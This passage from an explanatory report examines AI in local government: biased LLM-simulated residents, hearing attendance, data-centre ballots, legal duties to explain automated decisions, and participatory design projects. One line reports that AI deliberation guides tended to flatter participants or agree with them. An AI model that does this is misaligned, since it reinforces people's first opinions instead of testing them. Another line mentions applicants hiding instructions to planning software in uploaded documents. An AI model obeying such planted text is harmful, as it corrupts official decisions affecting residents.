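| Average | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Qwen underestimated the gap among Republicans and overestimated it among independents, so the errors partly cancelled out. Its answers also varied far too little within groups, with about a tenth of the variance of real people's answers in a typical group. Reversing the order of the questions changed Qwen's owner–renter gap by 0.37 points, more than the gap itself.

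All eight models were small by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. But the larger models in the experiment were not consistently more accurate, and other research has found similar problems. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on two long-running surveys of social attitudes and values. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the best conventional statistical method. *Necessary for What?* (2026) and *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) review earlier studies in which models approximated overall opinion but distorted the differences between groups.

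This is a particular danger for minorities, because an accurate total can hide a serious error about a small group. If a group makes up 5% of a city and the model overestimates its support for a plan by 40 percentage points, the citywide figure is wrong by only two points. Cai and colleagues cite research on 60 groups of Americans in which models represented older and widowed people especially badly. Zhou and Jin made sure their simulation included elderly people who lived alone and families with a sick member, but a language model still guessed what these groups needed.

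Simulated residents are more useful for finding arguments than for counting supporters, a distinction drawn in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). If an agent objects that a new path has no lighting, a planner can check the drawings, however many real people would have raised the same objection. Simulations can also help test software before residents use it, as researchers did in the Finnish city of Turku (*Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning*). MIT Media Lab makes a much bolder claim for one of its projects, calling it "an efficient consensus machine", but agreement among simulated residents is at best a forecast of what real residents would agree to.

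### Who speaks at real hearings

Defenders of these tools can reply that ordinary participation does not represent the public either. The best evidence is in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, for which Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and matched speakers to voter and property records.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
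|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 48% | 53% |
| White and not Hispanic | 62% | 46% |
| Democrats | 54% | 48% |
| Homeowners | 74% | 70% |

About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a meeting in a given year. People who spoke more than once were about a quarter of speakers but made 62% of the appearances. Meetings with more land use and zoning on the agenda drew more speakers. The racial gap may be slightly overstated because African-origin names were harder to match to the records, but the comparison also leaves out residents who are not registered to vote, including noncitizens.

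A parent who works evenings could use an AI tool to learn what a proposal involves and write a comment after the children are asleep, and someone who speaks little English could do the same in another language. AI can also help people think a proposal through. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), 200 real participants could talk to AI guides about a street project before sending their views to the city. Eight remarked, unprompted, that the guides tended to agree with them or flatter them, so such a guide may strengthen people's first opinions instead of testing them.

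Making it easier to comment may not change who comments. When Californian cities stopped letting people speak by video or telephone, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Speakers were no more representative in cities where more people took part, and the age gap was larger there. If the people who already attend are also the first to use Objector, the AI tool will amplify their voices. Remote access only saves people a journey, but a writing tool also helps with language and planning rules, so it might reach different people. A city could test this by offering the tool to randomly chosen households and recording who comments.

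The unrepresentative attendance at hearings is a weaker argument for simulating comments, because a city can survey a representative sample of the people who do not attend, or choose residents by lot to deliberate. Both cost more than running a language model, but the answers come from people the decision will affect.

### Data centres on the ballot

Some American residents have bypassed hearings and voted directly on data centres, the large buildings that house computers for AI and other services. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to unofficial results in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026), an article for the planning website Planetizen. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% voted to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts.

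Residents started most of these votes through petitions, which accounted for 31 of the 38 measures counted in September. By early October, there had also been 42 attempts to remove local officials from office over data centre projects. This shows that many residents were unwilling to leave the decision to the usual process. The result of the votes does not mean that nearly every American community opposes data centres, since people are most likely to organise a petition where opposition is already strong.

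Sanchez does not think AI caused this frustration. He suspects the usual process often looked closed to residents. In Palm Beach County, Florida, commissioners listed a proposed data centre among items for quick approval. Residents objected and asked for "the real information". The commissioners rejected the project in July after a meeting of more than 12 hours, but by October the public still did not know which company would have used the building.

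Ballots avoid some of the problems with comments. Officials check that each voter is registered and count each vote once, so nobody can add 20,000 votes overnight. Voters are also probably more representative than people who speak at public meetings. In California, white people's share of speakers was 16 percentage points higher than their share of other registered voters. Nationally, their share of voters in 2022 was only about 7 points higher than their share of voting-age citizens, according to census figures cited by Martin and Venugopal.

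But a ballot offers only yes or no. Voters can use it to ban a data centre, but not to negotiate how loud its cooling fans may be or where its water should come from. They also can't use it to report a collapsed drain, so planners still need written comments and somebody to read them.

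## Legal duties to disclose, explain and review automated decisions

Suppose an English council refuses permission for a kitchen extension after an AI tool drafts the assessment. The tool measured the gap to the house next door from a drawing the homeowner had already replaced, so the draft gave two metres instead of the three shown on the current plans. The officer missed the mistake and signed the refusal. The homeowner has to discover the wrong figure and find someone with the power to correct the decision.

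Under ordinary planning law, the homeowner can already read the council's reasons and appeal to an inspector, who will have the current drawing. The inspector can grant permission but cannot fix the tool or warn other applicants about it. Newer rules require some governments to disclose their systems, assess them before use, and explain or review individual decisions. Most of these rules would help this homeowner less than the appeal would.

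### Public lists of algorithms

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses, with their purpose, data and safeguards. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar, in *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?*, credit them with turning the resident into "an informed stakeholder". Registers can do this only if they are reasonably complete and residents read them.

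The early registers were far from complete. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) criticised Amsterdam's register when it had three entries, one of them for automated parking checks. The paper warned that a register that left out contentious systems could widen the gap between what the city knows and what residents know. Amsterdam has since become more open and has registered even the Smart Check pilot.

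The Dutch national algorithm register opened in December 2022, and public bodies join it voluntarily. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on it, including a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use. The register's form has no separate field for training data, so an entry for a fraud model could omit that the model was trained on caseworkers' past suspicions.

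Some municipalities list sensitive systems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a municipality whose register lists 18 systems in use, and examines a program that helps its caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare.

Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that central government departments have had to use since February 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025. The total has since reached 125, according to OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and departments met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. Ministers have given different counts. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July that there were over 70 records,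 while Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, said in November that there were "over 36".

Nobody outside the departments checks whether they identified every tool. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, point out that the British standard has no statutory basis, outside review or penalties. Each organisation also decides which changes to a tool are important enough to report. Councils do not have to take part, although the government recommends it.

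There is little evidence that residents use any of these registers. Pi and colleagues cite a case in which civil society groups used British records to investigate the government, which suggests that specialists are more likely than residents to read them. In March 2026 the British government evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, it did this by analysing the records themselves. This method can show whether the records are clear, but not whether anyone has read them.

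Registers seem to have more effect on the officials who fill them in than on residents. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. A department that discovers at this stage that it has no legal basis for a system may save residents a great deal of trouble, even if they never read the register.

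The homeowner could look for an entry on the planning tool, but the council need not have published one. At best, an entry would confirm that the tool drafts reports and officers review them. Only the tool's log can show which drawing was behind this refusal, and the homeowner would probably have to request it under the Environmental Information Regulations, which cover most planning records. The council might refuse on the ground that the draft was unfinished or commercially confidential, though it would have to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

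China's register has much more force. Companies there must register public-facing algorithms before launching them, and app stores have removed products that did not comply. The authorities collect detailed technical reports but release only basic facts, in batches of Word documents, so the state gets far more information than the public does. The register is aimed at companies, so it would not normally cover a city brain that officials use to direct other officials.

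### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, requires an assessment before a system goes into use, whereas a register entry usually describes a system that a government has already chosen. The directive covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having someone sign the result.

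The department answers about 100 questions. Some cover risk, such as whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they last, and whether the algorithm is difficult to explain. Others cover mitigation, such as consultation, data checks and ways to appeal. The department's share of the available risk points determines the level.

| Level | Share of risk points | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
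|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | The program |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The program |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | An official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very serious and permanent | An official |

From Level II upwards, the department needs a review by outside experts. It must also give people a meaningful explanation of a refusal, at least if they ask for one.

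Mitigation can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may reduce its risk score by 15%. Suppose a city voluntarily follows the directive for a program that recommends decisions on house extensions. The program scores 110 out of a possible 200 risk points, or 55%, which puts it in Level III. The city has 78 out of 100 mitigation points, so it gets no reduction. It then documents its data checks more fully and gains two more points. Its risk score becomes:

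110 × 0.85 = 93.5 points, or about 47%

The program is now in Level II, so the city may let it refuse applications without an official's involvement, although the software hasn't changed. Any system with a risk score between 51% and about 59% can drop a level in this way. Rewarding mitigation makes sense, because a good appeal process reduces the harm a mistake can do. But the full score reduction applies only once the mitigation score reaches 80%, so a city two points short has an obvious incentive to overstate its mitigation measures.

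The department completes its own questionnaire and must publish the result. Publication allows outsiders to challenge a generous answer, but it may not help people understand their own cases, as the Canadian visa applicants on Reddit found. The duty to explain is more useful to the homeowner. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main factors behind the decision, so it would probably reveal the two-metre figure. However, the directive does not bind Canadian cities, which receive the planning applications.

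### The European rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. A city will have to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city will send the results, which do not include a score, to the national supervisory authority, and a summary will go into an EU database.

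The duty depends on whether a use is listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises the list as including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice. A welfare model like Smart Check would almost certainly be covered.

Planning permission is not on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, gives tools that assess applications for "public permits or licences" as an example of "other AI systems" in which bias can arise. It lets the operators of such tools process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, but does not oblige them to look for it. Homeowners in Amsterdam or Vienna would therefore probably get no rights assessment of a planning tool, and those in England would not get one in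 any case, because the Act does not apply to English councils.

The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These are the dates as they stand in December 2026.

| Provision of the AI Act | When it applies to systems on the Annex III list |
|---|---|
| Right to complain and right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, with a doubt about high-risk status |
| Human oversight and rights assessment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
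| Duties for public-sector systems already in use by December 2027, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |

A city that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 could thus have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the model's design before then. This gives cities a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

### Decisions that software makes alone

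Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, normally with safeguards such as human review.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most of the systems that cities use. A planning tool that recommends refusal leaves the decision to a person, as does a welfare model that sends a file to an investigator. If a person's signature were always enough to avoid Article 22, an organisation could have staff sign automated recommendations without assessing them.

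In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused credit to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

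The same reasoning could apply to a public body that almost always follows a supplier's recommendation. It is harder to apply to the planning refusal. The council both ran the tool and made the decision, so the homeowner at least knows whom to ask. The tool also assessed a building, and a court might doubt that the distance between two walls is personal data in the way a credit score is. English courts may also take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain had left the EU.

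### What counts as an explanation

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Vienna's city administration was supposed to enforce an order for Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check, but refused because it thought the firm had already disclosed enough.

The court decided that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the company had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

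Pamuk's objection to explaining decisions by telling people what to change is much weaker in planning, because officers often suggest changes to a design anyway. If the council said it would have approved the extension with a three-metre gap, the homeowner would immediately know that something had gone wrong. But this ruling gives no direct right to such a statement, because it concerns only decisions covered by Article 22.

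The AI Act partly closes that gap. Its Article 86, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even if an official made the final decision. The person affected can demand that the organisation clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a benefit claimant could go to the city without tracing the supplier.

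It is unclear when people can start using this right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change that date, because it postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But one of those sections contains the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. A city could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The claimant's reading fits the purpose of the right better, but courts will have to settle the question.

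Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a national supervisory authority, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but this does not guarantee a decision on the complainant's case. In mid-2026 several countries had still not appointed all the authorities they needed.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Experiments suggest that reviewers with these powers still miss many errors. The article gives the claimant no personal right to invoke, but from December 2027 a claimant will at least be able to ask whether the official had the training and authority that the Act requires.

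### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them give their views, contest the decisions and obtain human intervention.

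According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, stricter rules still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. These rules might cover a householder who applies for a downstairs bathroom because of a disability.

The British rules still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that may define meaningful involvement. The definition matters for planning because an officer who signs a finished report within a minute may not count as meaningfully involved.

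A careless review can therefore leave a person with fewer data protection rights than no review. The homeowner could demand that an official consider the refusal if none had meaningfully done so and the data were personal enough for the law to apply, but the new safeguards do not apply if an officer considered it badly. This matters less in planning than elsewhere, because the inspector will look at the case again however long the officer spent on it. A person refused a discretionary council grant may have no comparable appeal.

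Britain has also had a statutory regime for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The homeowner could use it to complain about inaccurate personal data, but even a successful complaint might correct the record without reopening the planning decision.

### People and programs the rules leave out

A neighbour who objects to an extension has even fewer rights than the homeowner who applies for one. Article 86 protects a person "subject to a decision", and a permission is addressed to the applicant. If the planning tool had made the opposite mistake, measuring a two-metre gap as three, the neighbour would lose daylight but could not demand an explanation under any of these provisions. The neighbour could ask for the tool's log, as anyone could, and then challenge the permission in court.

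Simple software can also fall outside the AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Peljto and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the definition, and researchers worry that fixed-rule eligibility programs will be outside it too. A European version of Robodebt might then need no rights assessment under the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply if no official took part. Canada's directive and the British transparency standard both define their scope more broadly, and about 10% of the tools on the British register are rule-based.

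None of these duties reliably ensures that correcting one decision leads to the correction of others affected by the same fault. Robodebt continued despite the tribunal's rulings, and an inspector who overturned the planning refusal would have no duty to find out how many other extensions the tool had measured from old drawings. A rule could require the council to report a confirmed error to the supplier and recheck similar cases, which would help people who had never thought to appeal.

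### Why governments limit these duties

Some of the reasons governments have given for keeping the duties narrow are better than others. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards that show organisations how to comply were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and going ahead would have raised costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had still published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management.

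It is reasonable not to punish a small city for failing to meet standards that nobody has written, but a city can tell a claimant which facts counted against them without a European standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement, but argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only bought time. On either view, the delay has left open the hard question of which duties justify the burden of complying with them.

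Explaining planning refusals more fully would take little staff time. If councils refused householder applications at the overall rate of 13%, they issued about 4,400 refusals in the first quarter of 2026. Spending an extra half hour explaining each one would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly seven hours per council over three months if 300 councils shared the work. Explaining each of the 20,000 notices that Robodebt sent every week would have taken far more time, but a scheme without enough staff to explain its debts probably has too few to check them.

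Suppliers' trade secrets can also limit disclosure. Murray told Parliament that suppliers must provide enough information for British transparency records, with exemptions for commercial sensitivity. The Austrian ruling balances these interests better, because a court or regulator sees the secret and decides what the customer needs to know. A council could also protect itself before then by refusing to buy a tool if it would not be allowed to disclose the reasons for the tool's decisions.

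Governments also fear that people will cheat if they know how a system works. The Dutch government used this argument to keep SyRI's risk indicators secret, and the EU will keep register entries on policing and migration out of public view. The fear has some basis in fraud detection, where a person might hide the pattern that investigators are looking for. It is mostly unfounded in planning, where an applicant who learns that the tool checks the distance to next door and moves the wall back by a metre has achieved the policy's aim. The exception is technical detail that would help an applicant hide instructions to the software in an uploaded document, which a council can withhold while still disclosing the measurements and policies behind a refusal.

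## Giving citizens a say in the design of public systems

Rights to an explanation or a review mostly help people after a government has chosen its software. Some cities and researchers involve people earlier, while the design can still change. This may let people change a system's goals, data or weights, or stop its use altogether. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients changed the city's fraud model but could not stop the pilot.

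### Toronto's Quayside

In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency that answers to three levels of government, announced that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, would plan a new district at Quayside. Sidewalk Labs wanted sensors throughout the district to collect data for managing it. The agency had bought the 12-acre site between 2007 and 2009, partly for affordable housing, according to the Ontario legislature's Standing Committee on Public Accounts in *Waterfront Toronto* (2021).

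Residents had no part in choosing Sidewalk Labs. The Auditor General of Ontario found in *Waterfront Toronto* (2018) that bidders had six weeks to answer a complex tender, although the agency had once allowed ten weeks for a public art project. Sidewalk Labs had also received more information beforehand than its rivals. The agency maintained that the process was fair and competitive. Its board received the agreement on a Friday and approved it the following Monday, a day before the announcement. A three-member committee of the board had studied drafts for a month without agreeing whether to support it. The first town hall took place in November, after the approval, so residents could comment on the company's ideas but not on whether a technology company should plan the district.

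In the consultation that followed, Sidewalk Labs met about 21,000 people in person, according to its *Public Engagement*, though this seems to include visitors to its showroom, which drew more than 11,000. A panel of 36 residents spent about 48 hours each on the project. The organisers selected them by lottery, and they met six times between April 2018 and January 2019, according to Participedia's *Sidewalk Toronto Residents Reference Panel* (2020). Another panel, of 12 people aged 19 to 24, asked for permanently affordable housing and extra protection for data. The company replied that these recommendations would "help inform" its work, Global News reported, but neither panel had a vote on the plan.

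In *DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019), expert advisers on Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel objected that Sidewalk Labs tended to create a solution and then consult people about it. Their main example was the Urban Data Trust, a proposed body that would approve the collection of data in public places. The proposal grew from one bullet point to a 40-page slide show in a few months, with no obvious public involvement. Only one of the trust's five board members would explicitly have represented the people whose data it governed. The advisers also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see a draft chapter, while the company previewed the plan to potential supporters with few or no restrictions. These were preliminary comments by individual members who were looking for gaps, but they describe specific events.

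Sidewalk Labs published its full plan in June 2019. Four months later it accepted major changes, which Waterfront Toronto set out point by point.

| | Company's plan, June 2019 | Agreement, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 190 acres | 12 acres |
| Construction | Sidewalk Labs as lead developer | Public competition for developers to work with it |
| Data | New Urban Data Trust | Trust dropped, public agency in charge |
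| Patents | Promise not to enforce its Canadian digital patents | Canadian innovators may also use its foreign ones |

More than 1,000 people took part in the agency's consultation in July. Many wanted the project kept to 12 acres, with strong public control and strict rules on data, according to Waterfront Toronto (2019). They got much of this, but the agency's chair had raised the same issues in an open letter before the July meetings, so the result was not due to the public alone. The agency also had leverage that residents lacked because, under Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), its contract with the company would end on 31 October unless both sides were satisfied. The day before that deadline, the Centre for Free Expression's *A public-partnership for secrecy?* (2019) complained that citizens had seen no information since the summer about how the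 agency was evaluating the plan.

In February 2020 the agency approved several large parts of the project (Planetizen, *Sidewalk Labs Cancels Smart City Plans for Quayside on Toronto Waterfront*). That month its expert panel still questioned whether some of the digital proposals were necessary (Roth, 2020, *Sidewalk Labs' digital proposals for Toronto's waterfront still lacks 'critical details'*). Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May, two weeks before the agency was due to make its decision. Its chief executive blamed economic uncertainty and said the 12-acre project was no longer viable "without sacrificing core parts of the plan" (Axios, 2020, *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs drops Toronto smart city project*).

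World-Architects' *Sidewalk Labs Abandons Quayside Project* points out that some of those core parts, such as freight tunnels and a timber factory, had always needed more than 12 acres. Public pressure to keep the project small may therefore have helped to end it. But the pandemic had unsettled the property market, and that alone might have ended the project. The agency then invited new proposals focused on affordable housing and long-term care.

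### Models that vote on people's behalf

People who comment on a plan rarely learn how much their comments counted. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried to solve this by building a small computer model of each person's priorities and having the models vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers each handled more than 100 donations on busy days and often chose recipients for convenience, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity faced a choice familiar to cities, between serving those in greatest need and keeping journeys short.

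Staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors took part over a year:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients, 40 to 50 times. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor.
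3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule.
4. They saw how both models behaved and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who got this far preferred the learned model, and five preferred their own rule.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The program combines the rankings and shows a dispatcher the top 12, and the dispatcher decides.

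A learned model is a weighted sum, like Boston's timetable score, but here each participant has their own weights:

score = w₁ × poverty rate + w₂ × travel time + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

The program combines the rankings using the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, a voter's *k*-th choice gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three stakeholders rank two possible deliveries, one to a nearby pantry and one to a shelter further away in a poorer district. Each stakeholder's first choice gets one point and their second gets none.

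| Stakeholder | First choice | Points, equal votes | Points, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pantry | 1 | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | Shelter | 1 | 24 |
| Volunteers | Shelter | 1 | 19 |
| Result | | Shelter wins 2–1 | Pantry wins 46–43 |

The weighted votes are those the project used, without the donors' 11. They are averages of what the participants suggested, and nearly all participants gave the staff the most votes because the staff run the service. There were three staff members and eight recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about five times as many votes as a pantry's or shelter's.

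The Borda rule can also favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Suppose there are two more possible recipients and everyone's vote counts equally. The staff member ranks the pantry first and the shelter last, while the other two rank the shelter first and the pantry second. The pantry gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and the shelter gets 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so the pantry wins even though two of the three voters prefer the shelter.

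Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
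| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread food more evenly and sent it to poorer areas without longer journeys. But the test does not show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues compared the models only with human dispatchers and random selection. An algorithm designed by the staff alone might have done as well, since any program that tracks past donations can avoid repeatedly choosing the same recipients, as a dispatcher relying on memory might. The system had also not yet been used in practice, where volunteers can decline a trip.

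Through participation, the charity learned that volunteers' models varied widely, whereas staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. The method of asking also affected one staff member's answers. She thought about daily operations and gave weight to travel time when choosing between pairs of recipients, but favoured income and poverty when writing rules. A city that used only one method might mistake the effect of that method for people's settled views.

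The people who ate the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that they usually knew nothing about how the deliveries worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. The participants did not decide whether the charity should have an algorithm, which it already wanted. Recipient organisations, volunteers and donors together held 54% of the votes. On Arnstein's ladder, that majority would be delegated power if it were binding, but here it produced only a recommendation. A human dispatcher made the final decision, though nearly all the participants were glad of that.

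*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using similar votes to govern AI systems built from parts that many people contribute. But the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, and state that their work does not put collective governance into practice.

### Proposals and budgets in Barcelona

Barcelona's city council launched Decidim, Catalan for "we decide", in 2016. On this free, open-source platform, residents can make proposals and comment on or support other people's. The council then posts its response to each proposal. The council first used Decidim to prepare a four-year plan for the city. By its count, roughly 40,000 people took part online or at meetings and made more than 10,000 proposals, about 70% of which went into the plan.

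That turnout was about 2.5% of the city's 1.6 million residents, which is small compared with election turnout but far above the share of voters who speak at Californian council meetings. The share of proposals adopted is harder to interpret. Suppose residents make ten proposals, seven for benches and cycle lanes that the council already wants and three for removing street cameras. The council can adopt 70% of them without changing its mind. A better measure would count the proposals the council carried out that it had previously opposed or never considered.

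Residents have more power when Barcelona uses Decidim for participatory budgeting, because their votes decide which projects receive a set sum of money. The counting rule can change which projects win. For example, ten residents might have €10,000 to spend. Six of them want a €6,000 playground and a €4,000 mural, and the other four want a €4,000 wheelchair ramp. If the projects with the most votes win, the six get both their projects and the four get nothing. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each resident €1,000 to spend, so the six can afford only the playground and the four can pay for the ramp.

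*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a separate project, extends this method. A committee of citizens defines the fields in which projects should have an effect, and its choices become settings in the algorithm that help determine which projects get money. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share, which is much easier for a resident to check than a council's general assurance that it listened.

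### Co-designing AI for Montréal's streets

Residents have also helped to build AI that rates public spaces or generates images of them. In the doctoral dissertation *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a city should treat such software as public infrastructure, like streets, and give residents a right to shape and challenge it. In one study, 12 people in Montréal rated 20 streets for inclusivity, accessibility, beauty and practicality. In another, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. People agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but real disagreement remained.

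The project used residents' ratings to train a model that predicts how different social groups would judge a street, and applied it to about 45,000 street images. This extends a few people's opinions to many streets, perhaps too many. A photograph may show a bench but not the security guard who moves teenagers off it, and Mushkani accepts that relying on images alone limits what a city can govern in this way.

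Mushkani also spent two years working with 30 community organisations on a program that generates pictures of public spaces. The organisations supplied 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria, and participants compared pairs of images 37,710 times. The project then adjusted an existing image generator to fit these preferences. In a test, residents favoured the adjusted version in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. They favoured the adjusted version in 70% of the judgements that were not neutral, but in only a third of the total.

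Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that residents need to discuss contested values, and warns against forcing a single answer. That is better than discarding the neutral answers, but some residents may have given them because they found both pictures equally poor, so a city would have to ask them for their reasons.

In *The status quo*, Jieutsa studied 77 documents and interviewed 13 municipal politicians and managers in Quebec about uses of AI such as finding potholes, timing traffic lights and answering residents' questions. Citizens had little involvement in introducing these systems. Jieutsa recommends citizens' assemblies and co-design, but residents may not want to attend an assembly about a system for finding potholes.

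Outsiders can also examine a system that is already in use. In workshops described in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, six participants each mapped who controlled a municipal welfare program, starting from its entry in an algorithm register. They added missing organisations and marked points the register did not explain. Staff from civil society groups asked about technical details and how people could complain, but the participants could not require the municipality to answer.

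### Turnout, capture, cover and cost

Critics of these arrangements object that few people take part. Eight of the original WeBuildAI participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can tire people out. Selecting people by lot, as at Quayside, avoids relying on volunteers, but a small panel still measures public opinion poorly. If 18 of 36 members support a plan, support in the whole city could plausibly range from about a third to two thirds. Such a panel is more useful for finding problems and testing arguments.

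Organised groups may also capture the process. A residents' association can gather support for its proposals on Decidim more easily than people who have never met. Equal Shares limits how much money a majority can take, but it cannot help people who do not vote. Lee and colleagues think participants would struggle to manipulate WeBuildAI because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. They are probably right about any single delivery, but a large pantry could still expect to gain over time by giving heavy weight to organisation size. The votes of other groups limit that advantage if those groups take part.

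Quayside gives more support to the objection that officials use consultation as cover for decisions they have already made. Sidewalk Labs cited its 21,000 conversations as evidence that the public had shaped the plan, but its expert critics could not tell what had happened to their advice. The critics asked for a document showing whether and how the company had dealt with each comment. Any city could publish such a document, which would make empty consultation easier to expose, although it would not give residents more power.

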